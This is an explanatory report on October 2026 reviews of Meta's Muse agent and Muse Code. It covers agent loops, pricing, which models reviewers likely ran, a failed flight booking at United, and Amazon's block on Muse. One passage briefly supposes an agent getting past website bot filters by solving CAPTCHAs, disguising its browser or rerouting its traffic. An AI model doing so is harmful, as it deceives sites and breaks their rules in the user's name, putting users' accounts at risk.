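# Hands-on tests of Meta's Muse agent and Muse Code, October 2026

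## What are Muse and Muse Code?

Muse is Meta's personal AI agent. It does jobs on a computer for its user, such as filling in forms, sending email and booking travel. Muse Code, a separate product for programmers, writes and changes software. Meta launched Muse Code in beta on 5 August 2026 and Muse on 8 September. On 12 October it released two new models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full.

Journalists tried both products around that last date. Gizmodo, an American technology site, tested Muse on restaurants, refunds and holiday flights. Mikah Sargent, host of the podcast *Hands-On AI*, gave it simple, hard and odd tasks, which TWiT's *What Is an AI Agent?* (2026) describes. Journal du Net, a French business site, tried Muse Code on programming work alongside Claude Code, a rival from the AI company Anthropic. All of these were hands-on tests, in which a reviewer tries a product on a few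 chosen tasks without repeated runs or a fixed scoring rule.

### From chatbot to agent

The language model inside both products takes in text and generates more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. A plain chatbot only shows that text to the user. If a user asks it for a restaurant table on Friday, it can at most suggest some places and explain how to book.

An AI agent contains the same kind of model. TWiT explains that the difference is the software around the model, which carries out the tool instructions the model writes. A tool can be a web search, a browser, a file or a small program. The agent uses its tools in a loop of planning, acting and checking. Suppose a user asks for a table for two near their office on Friday at eight.

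1. The model writes a plan: search for restaurants near the address, see which ones open on Friday evening, look for a free table.
2. It writes an instruction for a tool, here a web search. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next.
3. The model compares the results with the request. The first restaurant has nothing free before half past nine, so that one is out.
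4. The loop starts again with a new instruction: open the second restaurant's website, pick Friday, enter two people. The page that comes back offers a quarter past eight.

A quarter past eight isn't eight, and only the user can say whether it will do. A well-designed agent stops here and asks. If the answer is yes, it submits the form, reads the confirmation page and reports the booking. (If the answer is no, it goes round again.)

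The checking step is limited because the model that wrote the plan also does the checking, and it mostly has to rely on the text the tools returned. If a listing is out of date, the agent may accept the wrong hours. If a website requires a login or blocks automated visitors, the agent may be unable to continue. As TWiT warns, the model can still make things up, such as an opening time that wasn't on any web page it read.

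### Muse

Meta markets Muse as something that acts, as distinct from a chatbot, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*.

Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a computer that exists as software on Meta's servers. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), this machine has its own browser and holds the agent and the user's data. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* adds that it has a file system and a terminal, a window for typed commands. Muse can therefore run programs as well as visit websites, and it can produce documents, PDFs, web pages and small interactive tools such as a spending tracker, which Meta calls Artifacts. Lellouche (2026), in *C'est quoi Muse, l'IA de Meta*, adds that Muse can make appointments by telephone. He compares it to OpenClaw, an earlier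 agent that is much harder to configure.

Because the loop runs on Meta's servers, it continues after the user closes the app. Muse contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before sending an email or making a purchase. Running on servers also lets Muse handle scheduled jobs. If a user asks for something every Thursday morning, Muse adds it to a list of recurring tasks and runs it without anyone opening the app.

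To the user, Muse looks like a text thread. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that people can name their agent, create an avatar for it and change how it communicates. Each user has one long conversation with Muse, and its memory persists across jobs, so it can act on a detail the user mentioned once, weeks earlier. This memory is useful, but it makes reviews harder to compare. Two reviewers can type the same request and still give Muse different inputs, because each reviewer's Muse adds what it has stored about them.

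Muse can use other services through a browser or through connectors. The browser works in principle on any website, but Muse has to navigate pages built for human visitors. A connector lets Muse read or act in a particular service directly. iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) lists Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook and Spotify among the services users can connect, along with Meta's own social platforms. Users choose which services to connect and how much access Muse gets to each.

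At launch, people in the United States could use Muse through an iPhone or Android app, at muse.ai, or in WhatsApp. By mid-October there was also a Mac app. Meta had promised support for its AI glasses but gave no date in its launch post.

On 15 October, TWiT listed the United States and Canada as the countries where Muse was available. The United Kingdom followed in November, according to iTouch.hu, and the European Union on 7 December, the date of Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026).

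Muse is free up to a usage limit. Two paid plans, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100, raise that limit. TechRepublic reports that Meta expects most people to stay on the free tier. *Meta Muse pricing*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI, puts the free allowance at up to 100 million tokens a week. Meta's launch post gives no figure, and TWiT says only that Meta measures usage in "Muse tokens".

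Meta charges outside developers $1.25 per million input tokens for Muse Spark, the model family that ran Muse at launch. At that rate, the 100 million tokens a free user could use in a week would cost $125, more than the most expensive plan costs in a month. Their actual value may be lower, because an agent re-reads much of the same text on every pass through its loop, and model providers usually charge far less for repeated text. Or a Muse token may be a different unit from an ordinary one. Either way, the vendor's figure is a rough guide at best.

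### Muse Code

Muse Code runs in the programmer's terminal on macOS or Linux and installs with a one-line command. It has no avatar or chat app. Campbell (2026), in *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*, reported that Meta released it on 5 August together with a new model, Muse Spark 1.2.

Muse Code uses the same loop that finds the restaurant table, but with different tools. A programmer opens a project and describes a change. Muse Code reads the relevant files, plans the change, edits the code and then validates the result, for example by running the project's tests. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again. A test is a more definite check than a restaurant listing because the code either passes or fails, but it only catches mistakes its author thought to look for.

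Much of the work on a large code base (the full set of files that make up a piece of software) is finding out what is where. Muse Code divides this work among subagents, which are helper agents that work alongside the main one. *Meta launches Muse Code coding agent* (Davison, 2026) describes how these subagents stay active for the whole session, so they don't have to gather the same information again for each task, as newly started ones would. They carry out next steps in the background and message the main agent when they have something to report. Meta claims that this saves time and that programmers have less steering to do on long jobs.

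Muse Code also keeps a log on the programmer's machine of every model call, tool run, approval and edit. After a crash, it can resume where it stopped. It comes with a few commands: /plan turns a task into a plan and waits for the programmer's approval, /grill stress-tests that plan, and /goal keeps the agent working toward a stated objective.

Meta trained Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code as a pair. According to Davison, the training included rejection sampling, in which the model attempts many jobs inside the program and is then trained on the good attempts. A trial of Muse Code therefore tests the model and the program together, and gives little evidence of how either would perform in a different pairing.

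Meta changed how it charged for Muse Code between August and October. At first developers paid by use, at a standard price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, according to the radio station WDEZ. The Next Web's *Meta enters the AI coding wars with Muse Code* reported a cheaper tier for developers who agreed to share their data with Meta. By mid-October Meta also offered four monthly subscriptions. The dollar prices below come from *Muse Wonder* (2026), an analysis of the launch by the French site Le Recul, and the prompt allowance comes from Amplifying's *Muse Code*, an entry in a tracker of coding agents.

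| Muse Code plan | Price per month | Allowance | Meta models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday Usage | $5 | 10 to 50 prompts per five hours | Muse Spark, Muse Wonder, Muse Image |
| High Usage | $15 | 5 times Everyday | The same |
| Power Usage | $50 | 20 times Everyday | Adds Muse Wonder Full |
| Maximum Usage | $200 | 80 times Everyday | Includes Muse Wonder Full |

The Muse app and Muse Code are separate products that use the same plan names at different prices. "Power" costs $20 a month in the Muse app and $50 in Muse Code, and "Maximum" costs $100 in one and $200 in the other. A reviewer who mentions a "Power" plan could mean either.

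Developers could still pay by use in October, at the old price for Muse Spark or at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Muse Wonder. Without a discount for repeated text, a long session with two million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost about $2.90 on Muse Spark and $10 on Muse Wonder. Muse Wonder Full had no per-token price and was available only through a subscription of $50 or more.

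Meta's developer page advertises "expanded global access" but doesn't list the countries where Muse Code is sold. Amplifying found that developers saw the prices and availability for their region only when they signed up, so the dollar figures in the table may not apply everywhere. The cheaper data-sharing tier was open only in selected countries, according to the software vendor Verdent.

Claude Code, the tool that Journal du Net set beside Muse Code, does the same kind of work with Anthropic's Claude models: it reads files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and submits changes for review. Scripps AI Enablement's *Claude Code* describes four versions of it, for the terminal, the desktop, the code editor and the browser. It was already one of the market leaders when Muse Code arrived, along with Cursor and Copilot. Muse Code was still tiny by comparison, at least in public. In its October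 snapshot Amplifying counted 568 public code changes that credited Muse Code and ranked it 29th of 47 agents. (The count misses private work and anything without a credit, so real use was certainly higher.)

### What a reviewer in France could use

Journal du Net tested Muse Code but not Muse, largely because Muse was closed to users in France throughout October. On 24 September, the French technology site Numerama reported that Muse would not reach Europe any time soon, and three weeks later it was available only in the United States and Canada. Muse opened in France on 7 December, the same day Lellouche (2026) published a test of it, *Meta lance Muse en France*.

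The evidence that Muse Code was open in France is less direct, because Meta published no list of countries. But the phrase "expanded global access" suggests it was, Le Recul was weighing up the subscriptions for French readers on 16 October, and Journal du Net got access to the tool. Availability may not be the only reason Journal du Net chose Muse Code, since a business site might have preferred the coding agent anyway. But in practice, Muse Code was the only one of Meta's two new agents that a French reviewer could try that month.

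## Did the October reviews test Muse Wonder itself?

Gizmodo's review did not test Muse Wonder, and TWiT's probably didn't either. Both reviewers used the Muse app, which did not yet have Muse Wonder when Meta announced the model on 12 October 2026. Muse Code got the model that same day, so Journal du Net's reviewer may have used it, but it is unknown which model the reviewer ran.

### What Meta released on 12 October

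Meta's launch post introduced Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, both built mainly to run agents. Meta built them on larger base models than before. A base model is what the first and biggest stage of training produces, before post-training teaches it to do particular kinds of work. Le Recul, which read Meta's thirteen-page technical document, reported that both models accept text, images, video and sound but answer only in text. They can take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for several long novels.

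Meta highlighted two abilities. The first is Active Memory, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* defines as carrying what matters to a user across conversations and bringing back the details relevant to the current task. Suppose a user mentions in passing that their mother uses a wheelchair, and three weeks later asks for a restaurant for her birthday. The model has to store the remark, which is the easy part, then connect it to the new request without a reminder and look for a restaurant with no steps at the door.

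Active Focus is the ability to keep going when a task gets hard by trying other approaches and recovering from errors. Meta's definition also includes asking for clarification when needed and checking in before doing anything important. If a restaurant's booking page crashes, an agent with little focus reports that it failed. One with more might look for the same table on a booking platform, find that it requires a $50 deposit, and ask the user before paying. Persistence has to be balanced against checking in, because an agent that never asks may pay the deposit without approval, but asking about everything would save the user very little work.

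Meta describes Active Memory and Active Focus as abilities of the models, so a reviewer can't confirm which model is running by looking for a button with either name. Behavior isn't a reliable clue either, because in September Muse already remembered things about its users and asked before making purchases. In one of TWiT's jobs, Muse stopped at a shopping cart for the reviewer's approval, which fits Meta's description of Active Focus and the older Muse equally well.

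The choice of model probably matters a good deal for jobs like the reviewers' errands. In its launch post, Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted during post-training and tasks it hadn't, varying how much computing each model could use per answer. Extra computing helped both models to a similar degree on the untargeted tasks. But Muse Wonder Full did better on those tasks than the Muse Spark trend would have predicted from its score on the targeted ones. Meta attributes this to the larger base model.

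A reviewer's errands are likely to include combinations of tools and demands that Meta never trained for, so a difference between the models ought to show in them. But Meta made the comparison itself, and the stronger model in it was Muse Wonder Full, while the model Meta promised for the Muse app was the standard Muse Wonder.

### Who got what, and when

On the first day, Meta released Muse Wonder in Muse Code and through the Meta Model API, which lets outside developers use Meta's models in their own software. Only Muse Code subscribers on plans costing $50 a month or more got Muse Wonder Full. Muse app users got neither. Meta wrote that Muse Wonder would "soon" power experiences in Muse and reach subscribers first.

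Journalists who covered the launch that afternoon reported that the app's upgrade was still to come. Blake's (2026) headline was *Meta Says Muse Is About to Get a Lot Smarter and Safer*. A little over two hours later, Keverenge (2026) wrote in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* that Muse Wonder would power Muse for subscribers first.

Meta's wording also suggests that the upgrade would cover only part of what Muse does. In its newsroom announcement, Meta promised that Muse Wonder would power "more of" Muse, and its launch post mentioned Artifacts, such as web pages, and "processes that require more intelligence". If the upgrade is partial, a single conversation could involve both Muse Wonder and another model. A reviewer with a paid plan would have trouble telling which model had done what, even after the rollout.

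Free users may have been waiting for a model other than Muse Wonder. According to the launch post, Meta would use Muse Wonder to develop specialized models and bring those to everyone using Muse. Meta's newsroom text, by contrast, uses the phrase "first to subscribers", which suggests that everyone else would get Muse Wonder itself later. The specialized models could be good, but a test of one wouldn't be a test of Muse Wonder.

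Cost is a likely reason for this order. Meta charges developers much more for Muse Wonder than for Muse Spark. Running the models surely costs Meta less than it charges, but the difference in cost between the two would add up quickly across a large free service. When Muse launched, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, told Axios that the paid tiers help cover the computing costs of heavy users.

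Neither of Meta's October announcements gives a date for the app, and it is unclear when subscribers first got Muse Wonder there. On 16 October Le Recul still listed it as coming "soon", but Le Recul took its information from Meta's announcement and a report in *Fortune*, so the entry may only repeat what Meta had said on launch day. No date is known for free users either.

### The two reviews of the Muse app

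Gizmodo's review, *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel* (Wright, 2026), could not have tested Muse Wonder. Wright used the free version of Muse, which has a weekly token limit, while Meta had promised Muse Wonder first to subscribers, who were still waiting for it. Gizmodo published the review at 10:45 am Eastern time on 12 October, about three hours before Blake's report on the new models.

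The review's timeline supports the same conclusion. One of the jobs was to find a restaurant for six o'clock that evening, before a play. Wright describes the evening as already over, and the article was online by mid-morning on the 12th, so that trial took place on the 11th at the latest. The article also links to a TechCrunch piece of 6 October, so Wright was still working on the text in the week before the launch. The trials may have taken place somewhat earlier.

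Wright's Muse therefore almost certainly ran on Muse Spark, the family that powered the app when it opened in September, and probably on version 1.3. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Meta released that version on 2 September, six days before it launched Muse. But Meta released it for Muse Code and the developer service, so its use in the app is an inference.

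There is no sign that Meta put an unannounced model into free accounts, and its announcement describes Muse Wonder's arrival in the app as a future event. However, AI companies sometimes try out a new model on a few users before announcing it, and Wang told Axios on 2 September that Meta had more powerful models in development.

It is harder to tell whether TWiT's review tested Muse Wonder. *The AI That Does the Thing* (2026), the page for the episode in which Mikah Sargent tests Muse, is dated 15 October, three days after the release. It lists the jobs he gave Muse but not the plan, model or recording date.

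Muse Spark is much more likely than Muse Wonder to have done Sargent's jobs. Muse Wonder could have done some of them, but only if he recorded after the launch on a paid plan, Meta started its rollout within three days of writing "soon", and his account was among the first to get the new model.

If Muse Wonder played a part, it was most likely in building the web page that Sargent asked Muse for. A web page is an Artifact, one of the few uses Meta had named for the new model. Even then, a different model could have handled his weekly news brief and day trip.

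### Journal du Net and Muse Code

The model Journal du Net used to test Muse Code is unknown, as are the date of the test and the subscription plan. If the test took place before 12 October, Muse Wonder wasn't available, and the newest model in Muse Code was Muse Spark 1.3. If it took place later, the model could have been Muse Spark 1.3 or one of the new models, because Meta kept Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code alongside them. Subscribers paying $5 or $15 a month could use Muse Spark or Muse Wonder, and those paying $50 or $200 could also use Muse Wonder Full.

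This affects how to read the comparison with Claude Code. If the reviewer used Muse Spark, a poor result for Muse Code would reveal little about Meta's best models, and a good one would be more impressive than it first seems. With Muse Wonder Full, the test would have set Meta's strongest available model against Anthropic's tool, which is what a reader in mid-October would probably assume. (The same question applies to the other side, since Claude Code also runs with more than one model.)

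Two people could both report testing Muse Wonder and have seen rather different work, because users can set how much effort a model puts into reasoning before it answers. Meta's own comparison shows that this setting affects performance.

The Rundown's *Meta Muse Wonder* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI courses, did specify the model and settings for its own small test, published on launch day. The test used the standard Muse Wonder at High effort, in version 1.4.6 of Muse Code. The task was to plan a fictional workshop for 24 people in a room booked from nine until noon, with six fixed-length activities that filled the three hours exactly. A second prompt changed the attendance. A third made the original plan impossible, and a good answer had to explain the conflict and ask what could change. Muse Wonder passed all three of The Rundown's checks.

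At least one October test used Muse Wonder, but it was narrow. The model used no tools and took no action outside the conversation, so it was working as a chatbot. The third prompt touched on one part of Active Focus, which is asking questions when something is unclear. But as The Rundown points out, the exercise didn't measure memory across separate chats or performance on jobs that take hours, and those are most of what Meta said was new. The guide also warns readers to check which model they have before presenting a conversation in the Muse app as a test of Muse Wonder.

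The table lists the conditions of each test. Entries marked "inferred" are based on dates and Meta's staged release, and the others come from the reviewers or their publishers.

| Review | Date | Product | Plan | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | Published 12 October, 10:45 am Eastern; restaurant trial by 11 October (inferred) | Muse | Free | Muse Spark, probably 1.3 (inferred) |
| TWiT | Episode dated 15 October; recording date unknown | Muse | Unknown | Probably Muse Spark (inferred) |
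| Journal du Net | October; day unknown | Muse Code | Unknown | Unknown |
| The Rundown | Published 12 October | Muse Code 1.4.6 | Unknown | Muse Wonder, High effort |

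## Why could Muse not book Gizmodo's holiday flights?

Two problems kept Muse from booking a flight for Webb Wright, Gizmodo's reviewer. The first was that its search turned into a long chat that he found hard to follow, though a better agent could have run a tidier search. The second would have stopped a better agent too. When Wright went to United Airlines to see whether he could pay with miles, he ran into the airline's ban on bots, and United's site rejected even the login he typed himself.

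Wright first gave Muse two smaller jobs, and he ended up finishing those himself too. He had connected it to his personal Gmail and Google Calendar. Muse was almost certainly running on the Muse Spark model.

### A table for two at six

Wright and his girlfriend planned to see a play that evening. He asked Muse to find them a 6 pm table in Midtown Manhattan that wasn't too expensive. He liked the look of its top choice, a Mediterranean place, and told Muse to book it and add the reservation to his calendar. Muse promptly did both, and the confirmation arrived in his inbox. Wright admits that this part felt good, and that he began to see why people like agents.

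Then he opened his laptop and looked at the menu. The prices were well above the budget range he had given Muse. He went back and forth with it a little longer, lost patience with its slow replies and decided it would be easier to walk into one of his favorite restaurants.

Muse successfully used other companies' systems to find a free table, reserve it and write to the calendar. Its mistake was in matching the restaurant to the request. Wright found the menu easily, so Muse could probably have read it before recommending the place. He doesn't say what Muse relied on. It may have used a rough price rating from a listing, or never compared prices at all.

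Wright approved the restaurant before Muse booked it, as Meta intends, but he hadn't seen the prices, so he couldn't catch the error. One line comparing the price of a main course with his budget would probably have been enough for him to notice. The mistake did little harm because he ate somewhere else, but a similar one on a plane ticket could cost hundreds of dollars.

### Refunds for late flights

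Long flight delays had recently forced Wright to pay for Lyft rides home in the early hours of the morning, and he wanted the airlines to pay him back. He gave Muse screenshots of his receipts and information about the flights. Muse wrote emails that he thought were decent and described as "courteous, but firm".

However, Muse had included a note to Wright in one of the drafts, saying that the airlines didn't accept refund requests by email, so he would have to copy the text into their websites. He entered his information by hand in a browser but used the text Muse had written.

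The airlines decide how they take claims, and Muse was right to report the restriction, but it put the note in a draft addressed to the airline. A reader can easily miss a note to himself there, and if Wright had pasted in the whole draft, the airline would have received the note too. The note also came too late, since it would have helped to know about the web forms before Muse wrote any emails.

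It is unclear why Muse left Wright to fill in the forms. Meta advertises form filling as one of Muse's jobs, and Muse had the receipts, the flight details and a browser. The airlines may block bots from their forms, or the forms may require a login. Muse may also have started with email and never tried another method. Wright doesn't say whether he asked Muse to fill in the forms or whether any airline paid.

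### The holiday flights

Wright cared most about having Muse book his holiday travel. He usually leaves this until the last minute, but he hoped to book early this year because fares were so high. Meta had promoted travel booking as one of Muse's main uses.

Wright estimates that he would have needed maybe twenty minutes on his own to compare round trips on Expedia, choose one and move on to checkout. He didn't time that or say how long he spent with Muse, so we can't tell how much time he lost. Total time would be a poor measure anyway, because an agent that takes two hours to search while its user does something else still saves the user twenty minutes. Wright got no such benefit because he had to keep replying to Muse during the search.

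Muse offered Wright various itineraries as the chat went on, and he kept scrolling back up to remember them. A travel site puts all its flights in one list, which the user can sort by price or departure time. In a chat, each new message pushes the earlier offers further up the screen. Eight itineraries, each with a price, four flight times and a layover in each direction, would contain 56 details, too many to remember. Muse could probably have built him a web page with all the options in one table and updated it during the search, but Wright doesn't mention getting such a table or asking for one.

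He did ask Muse to connect to Expedia, and it replied that it couldn't connect to the site directly. The likeliest explanation is that Muse had no connector for Expedia. This isn't evidence that Expedia refused Muse. Muse also has a browser, and Wright doesn't report whether it tried to open Expedia there. (Muse could also have been wrong about its own abilities, as language models sometimes are.)

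Wright then realized he might have United miles to put toward the trip, which looked likely to cost more than $1,000. To check, he needed United's website, but United prohibits bots from accessing it, according to the legal terms Wright links to. He doesn't describe what appeared on the screen, so it's unclear whether United's software blocked Muse or Muse stopped because of the rule.

Muse asks the user to operate its browser by hand at obstacles like this one, which is called manual takeover. The browser appears in a window inside the chat, where the user clicks and types to get past the obstacle so that the agent can continue.

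Wright typed his United login into that window, and the site didn't accept it. He doesn't say why, but the browser's location is a likely reason. Muse's browser runs on Meta's servers, so even when Wright types the login himself, it reaches United from there. Security software often treats logins from server addresses as suspicious, because thieves use rented servers to try out stolen passwords. But a typing mistake, or an extra verification step that didn't work in the small window, could have looked the same to him. Trying the same login in an ordinary browser a minute later would have been an obvious check, but Wright says only that he left Muse and handled the task himself.

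The rejected login is a bigger problem than one missing miles balance, because Muse relies on the user to take over manually when it can't use a site alone. If a site rejects Muse's browser even when the user is typing, the user has to leave the app and do that part of the job from the beginning.

Wright doesn't report asking Muse to buy any of the itineraries it found. His test ended before any payment, so it doesn't show whether Muse could have bought a ticket from an airline that gave it access.

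### How websites keep agents out

United's legal terms are the simplest kind of barrier, a written rule. A ban on bots in a site's terms of use gives the company grounds to close a customer's account or sue whoever runs the bot, but it doesn't stop the bot from loading a page.

Many sites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists visiting programs by name and the pages, sometimes all of them, that each should stay away from. The major search engines' crawlers, which collect pages for an index, mostly comply. The file is of little use against a personal agent that browses under no name of its own. Muse had no such name for Amazon to list, according to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026).

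A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the photos that contain a bus. Muse leaves these for the user to solve. A strong model might well be able to solve one, but the site uses the puzzle to check that a person is present, so an agent that solved it would be deceiving the site.

Finally, a site's software can check each visitor's network address, browser details and click rhythm, and block those that look automated. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, explains that a site may block an agent for security reasons or on purpose, but may also mistake it for a scraper, a program that copies a site's content in bulk. A user who sees only an error page can't easily tell which has happened.

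Wright tested Muse as more companies were putting up such barriers. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed in October that they were keeping AI agents out of customers' accounts because of security concerns, according to Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which excerpts a report by The Verge. Some users also complained that their agents had stopped working on Cars.com and the rail company Amtrak's site. Those complaints are weaker evidence than the banks' statements because neither Cars.com nor Amtrak had confirmed a block, and the agents may have triggered an ordinary security filter.

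United went further a month after Wright's test. *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) reports that on 11 November the airline announced it would block AI bots from booking tickets for travelers, citing data privacy and regulatory compliance. The ban also covers check-in and account changes, according to Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026). United's argument is partly that an agent needs the customer's personal information and a means of payment to book a flight. *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* (Campbell, 2026) adds that the airline believes agents may break Department of Transportation and Federal Aviation Administration rules.

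This announcement can't explain what happened to Wright in October, when United had only its general terms against bots and whatever security software it was already running. But it makes a better result at United less likely for anyone who repeats his test. The November ban applies only to "unauthorized" third-party agents, so United could still approve some.

### What a better model would change

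Wright's complaints came from different places, and a more capable model would help with only some of them.

| Problem in Wright's test | Where it came from | What a better model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant over budget | Muse | Read the menu before recommending it |
| Note hidden in an email draft | Muse | Tell the user separately, before drafting |
| No refund requests by email | The airlines | Offer to fill in the web forms, if the airlines allow it |
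| Flight options scattered through the chat | Muse and its chat format | Keep one list and update it |
| No direct link to Expedia | Probably a missing connector | Nothing, unless Meta adds one |
| Ban on bots | United | Warn the user early and suggest another route |
| Rejected login | Unknown, probably United's security checks | Very little |

The model, the software around it or the load on Meta's servers could each have caused Muse's slow replies, and it is hard to tell which did. A larger model might even be slower.

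A better model would still be subject to United's ban, which applies to every bot. The airline's software screens visits by their connection and browser, neither of which depends on how well the model plans a trip. If Meta had replaced Muse Spark with Muse Wonder, Wright's login would still have come from Meta's servers.

A stronger model could still have made the ban less inconvenient. It might have told Wright at the start that it couldn't enter United's site, asked him to look up his miles in his own browser, and then used that figure to compare fares. Only he could do the lookup, and it would have taken him two minutes. In its October announcement, Meta promised this sort of recovery under the name Active Focus, which would have helped here.

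An agent that keeps trying after a site refuses it might disguise its browser or send its traffic through another address. That could get it past some filters, but it would break the site's rules in the user's name, perhaps with the user's account, and give the site good reason to tighten its filters for everybody.

A lasting fix requires the websites' consent. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that each site publish a file, agent-permissions.json, stating what agents may do there. The paper argues that many agents would comply if given the chance, as search crawlers do with robots.txt, and that sites could then block only the agents that break the rules. An airline could let agents search fares but allow only people to book. The paper acknowledges that the file could not force a dishonest agent to obey it. Not every site will want to take part, either.

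Sites would also need to know which agent is visiting. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes one method, Web Bot Auth, in which a bot proves its identity to a site cryptographically so that another program can't simply use its name. In a second scheme, which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, a site that already knows the person behind an agent issues a token that vouches for them anonymously, and the agent shows it to other sites. Cloudflare sells security and traffic services to websites, so it has a commercial interest in such systems. They would reduce accidental blocks, since a site would no longer have to guess whether it was dealing with a scraper. But they would also make deliberate blocks easier, because a site like United could recognize Muse with certainty and still turn it away.

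### Amazon's ban on Muse

The best-documented refusal of Muse came from Amazon, three weeks before Gizmodo published its review. Less than two weeks after Muse's release, people who used it to shop on Amazon began to see a popup that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon said the block began on the evening of Sunday, 20 September. Bishop (2026) reported it later that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

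Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, but Meta declined, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson argued that apps that buy from other businesses for their users should work openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which deal with airlines.

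The travel comparison fits Wright's test fairly well. Expedia can show fares and take bookings because it has arrangements with the companies whose tickets it sells. Muse used a browser to open United's site for a customer who wanted to log in, and there was no sign that it had a similar arrangement with the airline.

Amazon also objected that Meta had never told it Muse would be using the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. It accused Muse of scraping account data, and complained that agents skip the personalized parts of its pages, so customers see products chosen without regard to their shopping history.

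Meta didn't respond when Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire asked about the block. In its launch announcement, it said that passwords users share go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. That doesn't quite contradict Amazon, because Meta itself says it stores the details. The companies disagree about whether storing them without the retailer's agreement is acceptable.

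Amazon based the block on its contract with customers. It had been fighting Perplexity, an AI search company, over a similar shopping agent since November 2025, when it accused Perplexity of computer fraud. By September 2026, according to Manic, Amazon could no longer use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law. Constantin also notes that Amazon relied on contract law both to block Muse and in the amended complaint it filed against Perplexity that Monday. This puts some of the risk on shoppers, because they agreed to the conditions, as the popup reminded them, and their accounts are at stake.

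Meta then looked for stores that would cooperate. By October it had partnered with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and others, which let Muse shop on their sites, according to Slashdot's extract from The Verge. Shopify, whose software runs online shops for many smaller businesses, opened its network to AI agents in general. Amazon resisted other agents too. Users reported that xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent called Instinct couldn't use its store.

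Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported on 25 November that the two companies had met several times to discuss connecting Muse to Amazon's store, citing people familiar with the talks. The main sticking points were advertising and search results. Amazon earns $68.6 billion from advertising, nearly a tenth of its yearly revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the ads. Executives also worried about the quality of Muse's results and about losing their direct relationship with customers.

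Amazon barely mentioned these concerns in its public case in September, which was mostly about security, privacy and openness. The security objections may be sincere, but if advertising is a main obstacle, Meta couldn't end the block just by handling passwords better.

Both sides have much to gain. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by October, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called shopping Muse's top use. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that purchases through agents could make up 10% to 20% of American online shopping by 2030.

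Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, played down the threat in October. He argued that few customers buy through outside agents, and called the experience "still not great" and no more convenient than going straight to a store. Wright would probably agree about the convenience, at least for flights. But Jassy was not neutral, and Amazon's own block was one reason shopping with Muse was inconvenient.

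In November, Jassy told a conference that Amazon might still allow outside agents if they offered a "fair exchange of value". Any deal would probably need approval from both Jassy and Zuckerberg, according to Herrera. As of 25 November, it was unclear whether Amazon and Meta would reach one.

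## How did Muse handle TWiT's simple, hard and odd tasks?

Muse completed all six jobs in TWiT's written summary of Mikah Sargent's episode, though for one, a weekly news brief, that only means it set up the schedule. Sargent was mostly pleased. The jobs needed only public web pages and Muse's own computer, so Muse was unlikely to run into the login problems and bot bans that had ended Wright's flight search. A seventh job, a shopping cart, came closer to those barriers.

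TWiT's *Welcome to Hands-On AI* (2026) promises that most episodes will last 10 to 15 minutes. If the 15 October episode kept to that length, each task got about two minutes of airtime at most, because Sargent also explained what agents are and went through Muse's settings. He may have spent longer on the tasks off the air.

TWiT labels the summary "AI-generated, human-reviewed", so its small details deserve some caution. The episode page's description confirms four of the jobs: the news brief, the day trip, a web page and a podcast. It also mentions the shopping cart, which the summary omits, but not the summary's restaurant search or change of personality.

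### A news brief and late-night ramen

Sargent asked Muse to send him the week's three biggest AI stories every Thursday at 9 am Pacific time, with one line and a link for each. Muse confirmed the schedule and added the job to its list of recurring tasks. TWiT doesn't report whether any updates arrived.

Setting up the schedule was easier than producing a good brief, which requires Muse to start on time without a prompt, search a week of news, pick three stories and link to pages that support its one-line accounts. Sargent didn't define "biggest", so two good briefs could contain different stories. A bad one might repeat last week's news or miss something announced on Wednesday night. Muse's confirmation of the schedule doesn't show whether it will produce a good brief.

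Sargent may not have had time to find out. The show comes out on Thursdays, so if he recorded the episode in the week before, his first brief was due the day the episode came out. Judging the job properly would take at least a month of weekly briefs.

For the second simple job, Sargent asked Muse for a table of three well-reviewed ramen restaurants near him that stayed open after 9 pm on Fridays, with prices and links. Muse searched restaurant listings and reviews and found three, which closed at 10 pm, 11 pm and midnight. It also included a gluten-free option, which Sargent needs but hadn't asked for.

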